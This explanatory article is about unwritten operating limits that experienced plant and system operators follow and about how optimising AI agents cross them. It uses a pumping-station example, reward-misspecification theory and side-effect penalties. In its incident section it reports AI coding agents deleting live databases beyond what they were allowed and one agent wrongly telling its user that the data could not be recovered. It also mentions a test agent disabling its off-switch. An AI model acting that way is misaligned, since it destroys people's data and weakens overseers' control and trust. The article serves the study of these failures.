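# Teaching AI agents the unwritten operating limits that experienced operators know

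## What an unwritten operating limit is

An unwritten operating limit is a restriction that experienced operators of an industrial plant or computer system follow even though it appears in no manual, specification or alarm setting. Operators are the people who run such a system day to day, such as shift workers at a waterworks or system administrators at a bank. For example, they might go easy on a pump they know is worn, leave one particular server alone, or put off risky changes during a frost or in the last days of a financial quarter. Newcomers usually learn these limits by working beside people who already know them.

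Companies now hand some of this work to AI agents, which have no such apprenticeship. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as a controller that has learned to set a building's fans and valves, or a language model that types commands into a server. Its objective is what people tell it to pursue, such as low energy use or a finished database migration. A constraint is a condition that its actions or their results must meet, even when breaking it would serve the objective. Engineers often write the two together: choose actions *a* that maximize *J(a)*, subject to *g₁(a)* ≤ 0, *g₂(a)* ≤ 0 and so on, where *J* measures the objective and each *g* stands for one constraint. "Keep the pressure below 10 bar" becomes "pressure minus 10 ≤ 0". An unwritten limit is a further condition, *h(a)* ≤ 0, that the operators' actions satisfy but nobody has written down.

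Plant staff say that much of what they know is not in the documents. Alden Olyniec's *Leveraging AI To Close Knowledge Gaps*, in Automation World, reports four live polls of engineers, managers and control room staff. Asked where the knowledge actually used to run the plant is held, 62% named a person rather than a system. When something goes wrong, 53% first pull up the trend screen and look for someone who has seen the problem before. This evidence is weak because Olyniec does not give the number of people polled and works for a firm with an interest in AI agents for control rooms. It is, however, consistent with the better-documented cases below.

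### The limits that somebody did write down

A plant has several layers of written limits. The outermost is the design limit, which is the pressure, temperature or load for which the maker built the equipment. Within that limit, the federal process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*), requires US plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of going outside them. A separate paragraph of the rule requires written operating procedures that cover operating limits, including the steps to correct a deviation. Plants confuse these operating limits with the safe upper and lower limits, and Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* attributes this partly to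 the phrase "safe operating limits", which isn't in the rule and implies that safety alone determined the numbers.

Integrity operating windows deal with slower damage. The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice *Integrity Operating Windows* (RP 584, 2021) describes them as limits on process variables that can affect the integrity of equipment if operation deviates from them for a predetermined period. For example, running slightly too hot for a year can thin a pipe wall, though an hour at that temperature may do no measurable damage. The practice has critical, standard and informational limits, as Inspectioneering Journal (2011) explained while it was still a draft. Roughly, operators act at once on a critical limit and within a set time on a standard one, and engineers follow the informational ones as trends. Such windows matter more as equipment ages, and most refineries run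 well beyond their design lives, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

Alarm settings, the values at which a control system alerts somebody, form the innermost layer. A written limit of this kind can still have no effect. In Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?*, a column of August 2026, Mike Karl recalls a night in 2003, less than six months into his first operating job, at a small water utility. A homeowner rang to report a roaring sound, and Karl found a tank overflowing. The booster pumps had kept filling it because its level sensor no longer read correctly. The control system showed a high-level alarm, but no one was watching the screen, and nobody had configured the alarm to stop the pumps or call anyone. Similarly, Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) observes that sites often define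 their integrity windows and then fail to set up or maintain a programme to manage them.

Computer systems have counterparts to most of these layers. The capacity of a disk or network link resembles a design limit. A service target, such as "99.9% of requests succeed over a month", sets the range in which the system should run. A runbook is a written procedure for a routine job or a known fault. A change policy sets who must approve a change and when, much as the process safety rule requires a plant to consider a change's technical basis, safety impact, duration and authorisation before making it. Permissions are stronger than any of these because they block the action itself, such as deleting a database.

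The process safety rule also allows for knowledge missing from the documents. The eCFR text requires the team that analyses a process for hazards to include at least one employee with experience of that specific process. If the original technical information no longer exists, the plant may develop new information alongside the analysis. But the rule covers only processes with listed chemicals above threshold quantities, or with large amounts of flammable gas or liquid. A station that only pumps water has no such duty, and its operators may never write down what they know.

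### The definition and its four cases

A restriction is an unwritten limit *for a given agent* when two things hold:

- experienced operators of the system keep to it, even when breaking it would serve the objective; and
- it appears in nothing that the agent receives, whether specification, instructions, procedures, alarm settings, permissions or files that the agent reads in the course of its task.

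The first condition concerns what operators do, so it covers rules they could not justify and rules that are simply wrong, since an unsafe habit can look just like a limit from outside. It excludes mere preferences, such as that of an operator who normally starts pump A first but readily uses pump B when B is cheaper to run. The second condition is specific to each agent, so a rule in the site handbook is still unwritten for an agent that does not read the handbook.

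Often a limit is unwritten because whoever wrote the specification never asked about it, though any operator could easily have said "don't start that pump again today". Operators recognise other limits by sight or sound but cannot describe them in words that a stranger could apply. For example, an operator may notice that a bearing sounds wrong or that a planned software release looks risky. This is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not stated or cannot state.

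A limit may also be written down somewhere the agent does not look, such as a binder, a closed support ticket or an old email. People miss these too, and one of the cases in Water Online involves a written procedure that nobody saw when they needed it. Everyone may also follow a limit after they have forgotten the reason for it. The rule is easy to state ("never open that valve"), but without the reason nobody can tell whether it still applies or when it would stop applying.

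The remedy depends on the kind of limit. An interview will recover a limit that nobody had asked about. It will recover much less of a limit that people recognise only when they meet it, so someone also has to collect examples. If a limit is written down somewhere the agent doesn't look, someone has to give it to the agent. If a rule has no stated reason, someone has to investigate it before anyone can say how far it extends. A rule can belong to two of these cases, as when an old memo forbids something without giving a reason and sits in a folder the agent never opens.

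### Borderline cases

Suppose a configuration file contains the comment "do not raise this above 200, billing breaks". The limit is written for an agent that opens the file, but unwritten for one that changes the value through an administration tool and never sees the comment. If an agent reads the comment but breaks the limit many steps later, it had the information, so the failure lies in how it used or kept it.

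A limit that somebody mentioned once in a meeting is harder to classify. Water Online has a real example, a piece of advice about hydrants. Such a remark clearly meets the second condition, because it doesn't reach an agent unless someone supplies a transcript or a note. It meets the first only if the operators who heard it now act on it. If nobody does, it remains advice.

A vague instruction usually leaves the actual limit unwritten. A specification may tell the agent to run the pumps "with due care", which the operators take to mean no more than two starts a day. The agent cannot work out that number from the instruction, so the limit counts as unwritten. A language model might use general knowledge that standing water freezes to guess that a shallow pipe needs some flow in winter, but it cannot guess which pipe is shallow or how much flow the operators keep. However, an agent whose account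 lacks permission to open a valve has received that limit in a blunt but effective form, even if nobody explains it.

### Wear margins

A wear margin is an unwritten limit that protects equipment from damage that builds up slowly and whose cost nobody has calculated. The wear from starting hydropower turbines is an unusually well-documented example. Each start heats the generator's windings and loads the moving parts, shortening the machine's life by an amount too small to notice at the time.

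Nilsson and Sjelvgren (1997), in *Hydro unit start-up costs and their impact on the short term scheduling*, interviewed staff who worked on generation planning at the eight largest power producers in Sweden. They wanted to know what makes a start costly, how much it costs, and how starts affect the producers' schedules. They found five causes:

- wear of the windings from temperature changes;
- wear of the mechanical equipment;
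- malfunctions of the control equipment during the start;
- loss of water during the start;
- loss of water during maintenance.

Maintenance after wear was among the largest costs of a start, together with the staff time and lost availability that followed control malfunctions. Lost water usually cost little. Most of the producers took starts into account when they planned, yet Nilsson and Sjelvgren concluded that the industry still needed better knowledge of the cost, and planning software that considered it. So the planners were keeping a margin whose size they did not know well. The interviews are good evidence that the practice existed, but they cannot show that the planners allowed the right margin.

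A schedule published in 2007 illustrates a plan without the margin. *Nonlinear Self-Scheduling of a Single Unit Small Hydro Plant*, by Pérez and Wilhelmi, treats production costs as negligible and uses a program to maximise one day's income from electricity sales. The program handles starts and stops but assigns them no cost. Its plan stays within the stated limits on flow and reservoir volume and returns the reservoir to its initial level at the end of the day. It also runs the turbine in the first, third, fifth and seventh hours and stops it in the hours between. The price in the fifth hour is a hundredth of a euro cent per kilowatt-hour higher than in the sixth, a difference of less than two euros on the fifth hour's output.

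Putting a price on each start changes the plan. Lundström, Olofsson and Önskog (2020), in *Management strategies for run-of-river hydropower plants*, studied plants that cannot store water and so depend on the flow of the river. They maximised the expected value of

∫ *f*(*t*) d*t* − Σ *c*,

where *f* is the income per unit of time in whatever state the plant is in, and *c* is the cost of each switch between states. If *c* is zero, the answer is trivial: run whenever there is enough water. For a plant with one turbine, using the 2015 flow of a small Swedish river, a strategy that always took the momentarily best state started the turbine three times in the year. The best strategy in hindsight started it once. Each of the two extra starts bought three days of running. Over the years 1980 to 2014 the momentary strategy earned about 8% less than the hindsight optimum.

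Those results assume that every start or stop costs 1% of what the plant would earn in a year at full capacity, a figure Lundström and colleagues chose for illustration. They say switching costs are hard to quantify even for an experienced operator. Part of the cost is the risk of damage. At the Akkats plant on Sweden's Lule river in 2002, a turbine stopped too quickly, and the rushing water destroyed the foundations of both the turbine and the generator.

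Norwegian producers have since written much of this margin down. In 2006, planners at Statkraft, Norway's largest power producer, still divided production among plants by hand, based on what Gjengedal's *Optimization in Short-Term Operation of Hydro Power Systems* called "subjective considerations". Gjengedal compared their plans with those of a program that subtracted a cost for every start. By 2022, scheduling software commonly included such costs, though they were often static or seldom updated, according to Eggen's *Operation-Related Maintenance and Reinvestment Costs for Hydropower Scheduling*. In Eggen's example of a 110 MVA generating unit with 150 starts a year, one start ages the turbine as much as 15 hours of normal running. An extra start costs 471 euros if it happens once and 656 euros if it becomes a permanent part of how the company runs the unit.

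Writing down the cost of a start exposed a second unwritten margin, the wear from running at low load. Eggen points out that the software usually has no charge for this wear, so it may keep a unit running at low output when power is cheap to avoid paying for a start. Eggen estimates the extra wear at 14 euros an hour. Eight hours would cost 112 euros, far less than a start, so on a single night the software's choice is easier on the machine. Beyond about 34 hours, the wear costs more than the start, but a program that counts only starts cannot detect this. All these figures rest on rough estimates of how much of the machine's life each kind of operation uses up, and Eggen calls estimating this the main challenge.

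Computers wear out too. Flash memory can be rewritten only a limited number of times, and administrators who know this keep heavy logging off it. In 2021 Tesla recalled about 135,000 cars in the United States because the flash chip behind the central display was wearing out. The memory's endurance was known, but each write seemed harmless when the software made it.

### Do-not-touch rules and seasonal cautions

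A do-not-touch rule forbids changes to one component, often after the reason for the rule is gone. Karl's overflowing tank is close to an industrial example. He had to decide how long the system could run with the booster pumps off, and what tank level would protect the pressure and the firefighting reserve. Somebody had chosen the operating levels for a reason, but the construction documents Karl found didn't explain them, and his operations manager was also new. People who inherit a setting like that have good grounds to leave it alone, because they cannot tell what depends on it.

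A well-known computing example comes from MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. The computer scientist Guy Steele told the story in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. Someone had glued a small switch to the cabinet of a PDP-10 computer and labelled its two positions "magic" and "more magic". Only one wire ran to the switch, so it should have had no effect. When Steele and a colleague flipped it, the computer crashed, and flipping it about a year later caused another crash. Leaving the switch alone was sound advice, although nobody could have explained why. The laboratory eventually removed the switch, and the computer ran well without it.

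A seasonal caution applies only at certain times. One case in Water Online involves a pump that operators distrusted every spring, a seasonal problem that a pump manual would not normally mention. System administrators half-jokingly call their custom of avoiding important changes just before a weekend "read-only Friday", because few people are around to fix anything that breaks. Finance departments expect similar restraint at quarter-end, as do shops during peak trading. Many retailers formally freeze changes around the end-of-year holidays. The freeze is a written limit for an agent that receives the change calendar, but the informal caution that administrators show in the week before it starts is usually still unwritten.

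### A pumping station as a running example

In this invented example, a pumping station has three electric pumps, P1, P2 and P3, which lift water through a long main to a hilltop tank that supplies a small town. Every 15 minutes, an AI agent decides which pumps run and which valves are open. It tries to minimise the electricity bill, and electricity prices change every hour. Its two written limits require the tank level to stay between 2.0 and 4.5 metres and the pressure in the main to stay below 8 bar. Alarms sound at those values. The station's operators also follow three other limits, which the agent has not been given.

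| What the operators do | Kind | What breaking it would save | Why it is unwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| They start no pump more than twice a day | Wear margin | Pumps could follow the hourly price up and down | Nobody asked, though any operator would say it |
| They never open valve V7 | Do-not-touch rule | V7 leads to a shorter route that takes less energy | Everyone observes it and nobody remembers the reason |
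| In frost they keep at least 15 litres a second moving through the main | Seasonal caution | All pumps could rest through an expensive evening | The figure is on a sheet in the station's filing cabinet, and operators judge by eye which nights count as frost |

On a freezing January day, the agent could start P2 five times, open V7, and leave water standing in the main from 5 to 9 p.m. The tank level and pressure would stay within their written limits, and no alarm would sound.

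## Why agents cross limits that nobody wrote down

An agent that ran the station this way in January would be working correctly by the only standard it has. The case for expecting such behaviour rests on four premises:

- the specification leaves out things that people value;
- an agent that optimises its objective gains by using up whatever the specification leaves out;
- human operators did not use it up, so nobody ever had to forbid it; and
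- the damage appears too late for anyone to correct the agent in time.

Suppose that moving some pumping to a cheaper hour saves $4 of electricity but requires one extra pump start, which causes $15 of wear. An agent that counts only electricity and makes 12 such moves a day records a gain of 12 × $4 = $48. The wear comes to 12 × $15 = $180, so the station loses $132 a day.

Nobody receives a bill for the $180 that day. Suppose the $15 represents a $45,000 overhaul spread over 3,000 starts. If the agent divides the extra starts equally among the three pumps, each pump makes four a day and uses up its 3,000 in 750 days, about two years. By then the agent has recorded $36,000 in savings, and the station must pay $135,000 for three overhauls.

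If the agent's objective included the estimated $15 of wear per start, the agent would make only moves that save more than $15, and the operators would hardly need their rule of two starts a day. The result also depends on the estimate of wear. If a start cost only $3, the agent would be right to follow the price, and the operators' rule would waste money.

### Why specifications leave things out

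*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract to an agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. A complete contract would state what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write one. The drafters cannot foresee everything, and each further clause takes time. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to prove to a court. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a question open until they know more.

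Each of these reasons applies to the pumping station. Nobody foresaw a worker who would start a pump five times in a day. Writing down every caution about three pumps would take weeks. "Stop if the bearing sounds wrong" is hard to turn into a formula. The managers may also intend to revise the agent's instructions after its first winter. For reasons like these, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

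Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom fill many of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase is later placed in its path and the reward counts only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A person whose contract pays only for boxes walks around the vase, because she expects that if she broke it, she would lose money, her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. Lawyers call an unwritten requirement like this an implied term.

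Operators also hold back because they may have to repair the pump themselves and because they usually earn the same salary whatever the electricity bill. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom to explain why the salary matters. Strong rewards for a task that is easy to measure draw effort away from one that is hard to measure, so an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Mechanics rewarded for each completed repair may mislead customers about which repairs they need.

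So the premise about human restraint is true of salaried operators, but much less true of people in general. The Swedish hydropower planners allowed for starts whose cost they knew poorly, but a planner on commission might not have. A station that hands its pumps to an agent scored on electricity alone replaces the worker and also strengthens the incentive. This can go wrong even if the agent is neither lazy nor dishonest. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that AI agents have no values except the objectives people program, and that conflict arises because nobody can specify those objectives completely.

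### What an optimiser does with an omitted quantity

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of the second premise. Their model describes the world as a list of *L* quantities, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s_L*), and makes these assumptions:

- People value every quantity. Their utility *U*(*s*) is continuous and rises whenever any one quantity rises.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is also continuous and rises with every quantity, so once resources run out, more of one thing means less of another.
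- Each quantity has a floor, *bᵢ*, below which it cannot fall.
- The agent receives a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the quantities, with *J* < *L*, and rises with each of them.
- The agent moves the world through possible states until the proxy approaches the highest value it can reach.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every quantity missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Suppose the proxy omits pump life, and some pump life remains. Giving up a little of it would free resources to raise something the proxy includes. The agent could therefore still improve its score, so the world hasn't settled yet.

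Reaching the floor need not be a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it may not even be a mistake. Their second theorem identifies when optimising an incomplete proxy can bring utility down to any level *u*, however low. The condition is that, for every *u*, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as *u* is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than *u*. Then, for every continuous, increasing proxy that omits something, each omitted quantity has a threshold *B* such that if the quantity's floor lies below *B*, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility to *u* or lower. If the set is not compact for some *u*, the result fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

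Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to produce the condition. As a quantity increases, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it must keep falling towards zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content and affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the system optimises only the first two, total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. Optimising other pairs leads to the same decline. A trial that ended during the early rise would look like a success.

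The theorem applies only partly to a pumping station. The agent there makes 96 decisions a day and has three pumps, so it can use up only so much pump life. The worst outcome is also less severe than the theorem allows, since a ruined pump can be replaced, although a frozen main could leave the town without water. Written limits on tank level and pressure also help by keeping the agent out of some states, but it can still sacrifice anything they don't cover. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the agent will sacrifice what nobody wrote down better than it supports any estimate of how much will be lost.

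It also fits some unwritten limits better than others. The agent can use up pump life a little at a time in exchange for cheaper power, but whether opening valve V7 does any harm depends on a fact that nobody at the station remembers.

Making the agent more capable doesn't solve the problem. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 result by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable agents often score higher on a misspecified reward and lower on the true one. At the station, a less capable agent might find three price-driven starts a day, while a more capable one might find twelve.

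### Why late damage matters

People can usually correct a bad objective once they see its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also modelled this, letting a person observe the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the agent off. If the agent might destroy any amount of an omitted quantity for a tiny gain, the best outcome the person can guarantee is zero, by switching the agent off immediately.

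The result is better if the agent wastes nothing and reduces the quantities the proxy omits only as far as doing so raises the proxy. A person can then keep updating the proxy to target the quantities that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement over the starting state as long as those quantities clearly matter more than the rest and the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

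This remedy assumes that the person can see every quantity. Staff at the pumping station see the tank level at once and the electricity bill soon afterwards, but they may learn about pump life only when the first overhaul falls due, after 750 days. If an unwritten limit guarded against a sudden pressure surge, the agent would probably break it once and staff would write it down that day. Slow wear doesn't alert them in this way, and in the meantime the recorded savings give managers a reason to leave the agent alone.

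### Whether the argument reaches language-model agents

The argument so far applies to a controller that searches for the lowest bill. An agent built on a language model instead responds to a request by choosing commands one after another, and it has learned from a vast amount of text about pumps, frost and careful administration. Most such agents would avoid knocking over a vase in their path. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjectured in 2018 that any robust solution would need norms from outside the reward function, and language models now supply some of those norms.

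This weakens the second premise, but an agent with good general sense can still cross the limits in other ways. It might ask a scheduling program for the cheapest plan within the two written limits. That plan would contain the same 12 extra starts, unless the agent noticed something wrong. The agent also lacks local facts, such as those about V7, which its training didn't cover. A competent engineer hired from another town would probably open the valve too. Finally, an agent that meets an obstacle partway through a task may take whatever step its permissions allow.

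For these agents, the argument needs a weaker second premise, which is that they take available steps that look helpful without knowing which ones experienced operators avoid. Incidents in computer operations offer a rough test. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) compares AI agents that respond to faults in computer systems to automatic control of a plant, because operations work also consists of control actions that keep a system healthy.

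### Three incidents in computer operations

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools build software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded, says the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had repeated its instructions to the agent many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters.

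None of those warnings limited what the agent could do. It had direct access to the live database, and SaaStr found that nobody could enforce a freeze on Replit's platform. SaaStr had also wrongly assumed that the preview and development versions of its application used separate databases, but that was a user's mistake about the system, not a restriction that experienced operators observed. The main failure was that the agent broke a written limit. Lemkin recovered the data himself, after the agent had told him that this was impossible.

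The second case is harder to classify. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when a credential didn't match. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored in the same volume.

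The agent's instructions prohibited destructive git commands, which alter the stored history of source code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's purpose covered the action, but its wording did not. The token's intended use is closer to an unwritten limit. Crane's firm had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and a colleague who knew this would have had good reason not to use it on a database.

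However, Crane had not realised that the token carried authority over the whole account. Crane complains that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that Railway did offer them, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data.

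Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as a confession. It is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event and can get it wrong, as Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

Amazon's case comes closest to an agent crossing an unwritten limit, but it has the weakest public evidence. In December 2025, a fault interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that one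 of the newspaper's unnamed sources said engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervention.

Amazon disputes the newspaper's account. It attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The safeguards it added include mandatory peer review for access to the live production system. Amazon's statement doesn't make clear whether engineers already expected a colleague to review such work before any rule required it. If they did, that expectation was an unwritten limit.

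| Incident | What written rules forbade | What permissions allowed | What people only understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Any change during the freeze | Direct changes to the live database | Development work would not touch live data, which was false |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Destructive git commands that nobody had requested | Deletion of any volume in the account | The token was for managing web domains |
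| Amazon, December 2025 | Unknown | Changes to a live service through a misconfigured role | Perhaps that a colleague should check first |

None of these cases clearly shows an agent crossing an unwritten limit. Replit's agent broke an explicit instruction, and the PocketOS agent ignored the plain purpose of one. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a smaller case from April 2026, in which Meiklejohn told a coding agent that a concert was live on stage and the app was failing. The agent changed the production database directly, although it already had a rule that every database change must go through a migration, a script that records the change.

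Writing a limit down is therefore not enough to make an agent keep it. The incidents give only modest support to the argument from omission, mainly through the PocketOS token. In the three larger cases, each agent had wider permissions than the people in charge had intended. The incidents also provide no evidence about late damage, since people notice deleted databases immediately. Slower damage, such as an agent wearing out three pumps over two years, would be unlikely to make the news.

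### Generic caution as a substitute

Since nobody can list every limit, some researchers have tried to make agents avoid side effects in general. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a method called attainable utility preservation. It is based on the idea that serious damage, such as breaking an expensive machine, affects the ability to achieve many goals. An agent that preserves this ability should therefore avoid much of the damage, even if nobody has told it what counts as damage.

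The designer gives the agent its main reward *R* and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most future reward the agent could collect on that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued the goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

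and the agent maximises

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

where Scale(*s*) = Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅) keeps the penalty in proportion and *λ* sets how cautious the agent is.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where the agent moved from square to square towards a target. Side effects included pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling the agent's own off-switch. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. The version that learned without a model of its world still disabled the off-switch, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead and gave too little weight to a later effect. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method scales to more complex environments.

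At the pumping station, suppose the tank is low on a morning of rising demand, so that the town needs the agent to start P1. The designer has chosen three auxiliary goals, with these invented scores:

| Auxiliary goal | Score if P1 starts | Score if the agent does nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Empty the tank for cleaning | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Keep P1 in good condition | 9.99 | 10 | 0.01 |

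The penalty is 4 + 2 + 0.01 = 6.01, and the scale is 5 + 10 + 5 = 20. With *λ* = 0.67, the default in the experiments, starting the pump reduces the reward by about 0.20. Two-thirds of that reduction comes from making the tank easier to fill, which is the purpose of starting the pump, and less than 0.2% comes from wear. A start that merely followed a cheap hour would receive about the same penalty.

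Staff could raise *λ* until the agent no longer gained from wasteful starts. The agent would then postpone useful starts too, letting the tank fall close to its written minimum of 2.0 metres and leaving little reserve for a fire or a pump that fails to start. The benefits are that the pumps would start less often and that the agent might well leave V7 closed if opening it changed what the station could do. Generic caution tends to help where the operators' limit is to leave something alone.

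The frost rule requires the agent to keep 15 litres a second moving from 5 to 9 p.m., which means pumping 216 cubic metres of water at the evening price. Doing nothing uses no electricity, and its penalty is zero because the formula compares each action with doing nothing. The bill and the penalty both give the agent a reason to leave the water still, and the main may then freeze.

Better foresight could make this worse. Suppose the agent predicts that resting the pumps will freeze the main and reduce its score for filling the tank from 9 to 1. Pumping would then leave that score 8 points higher than doing nothing would, and the formula penalises the whole difference. Turner and colleagues penalised increases as well as decreases because an agent that expects people to shut it down could otherwise prevent the shutdown and gain ability on every auxiliary goal without penalty. Penalising only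 decreases would remove the penalty for pumping, but resting would still go unpenalised.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a similar objection to minimising impact. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, taking the time to go around the vase may be the wrong choice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a different form of caution, in which the agent keeps every quantity the proxy omits at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. At the station, the agent would have to keep pumping through the frost, because still water would freeze. But it would have to know that the condition of the main was one of those quantities, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of them.

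Another general safeguard is to make actions reversible, which doesn't require a list of limits. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began holding every deletion made through its API for 48 hours so that customers could undo it. This works well for data but can't undo physical damage such as a worn winding or a burst pipe.

A designer can also replace "do nothing" with another baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates attainable utility preservation with a baseline action for comparison. On a freezing night, the designer could choose "keep 15 litres a second moving" as the baseline, and the agent would then be penalized for letting the water stand. Somebody would first have to find the sheet in the filing cabinet and ask the operators which nights they count as frost.

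## What operators can say when asked, and how to ask

The most direct way to find an unwritten limit is to ask the operators who follow it. They can report only what they can put into words, and philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how much that is. Experiments from that debate suggest which questions an operator can answer.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out an acquaintance's face among a thousand strangers but usually can't say how they do it. What people can tell also depends partly on how somebody asks. Polanyi noted that a witness who could not have described a face can still assemble a likeness of it if police officers show him a large collection of noses, mouths and other features.

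The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unstated:

- People could state relational knowledge but haven't, because they keep it secret, don't realise that others lack it, or have never been asked.
- Somatic knowledge lies in a trained body and brain, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. The person who has it cannot state it, although a scientist might describe it from outside.
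- Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part. An example is how drivers in a particular city give way to each other.

The rule against starting a pump more than twice a day is relational, since any operator at the station would say it if asked. Mike Karl describes a real case like this in his Water Online column. He knew that flushing the pipes was part of the solution to a problem, but not which hydrants to open or in what order. A senior operator knew where iron and manganese had settled and which way the water flowed locally. Opening the wrong hydrant could spread the trouble for days instead of containing it to a few hours. The senior operator explained all this at a stand-up meeting, but nobody recorded his reasoning.

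Recognizing that a bearing sounds wrong is somatic knowledge. System administrators' caution before quarter-end is partly collective knowledge, because it depends on what their colleagues currently consider risky and which exceptions they accept. An administrator could list last quarter's exceptions and still be unable to give a rule for next quarter's.

The rule about valve V7 fits none of the three, because the reason for it is forgotten rather than tacit. Operators can't supply that reason however well they are interviewed, though a retired colleague might remember it. The figure in the frost rule is already written down, but judging by eye which nights count as frost looks somatic. It may look that way only because nobody has asked the right question.

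### The simulated sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, tested whether people who can control a system can also answer questions about it. Participants ran a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they chose how many workers to employ, and they tried to hold output at 9,000 tons. Nobody told them the equation behind the simulation:

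*Pₜ* = 2*Wₜ* − *Pₜ*₋₁

Here *Wₜ* is the number of workers in hundreds, *Pₜ* is the resulting output in thousands of tons, and *Pₜ*₋₁ is the output on the previous turn. Both quantities run from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of the turns, the computer also moved the output one step up or down at random.

If the last output was 5,000 tons, 800 workers produce 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. Adjusting the workforce after each output works better than the obvious strategy of finding the right number and keeping it, which fails. Leaving the random steps aside, 900 workers hold the output at 9,000 tons once it is there, but starting from 6,000 tons, they produce 12,000 and 6,000 tons alternately without end. If the target is 9,000 tons, the better choice is a number about halfway between the last output and the target, so 700 or 800 workers after an output of 6,000 tons.

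Across three experiments, practice made people significantly better at running the factory and similar systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Spoken instruction improved their answers but not their control. Thinking aloud made no difference by itself, but combined with instruction it improved control. Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system better tended to answer worse. Broadbent and others took such results as a sign that people learn in two separate ways, only one of which produces knowledge they can report. If that were right, the operators who run a plant best might be the least able to explain how they do it.

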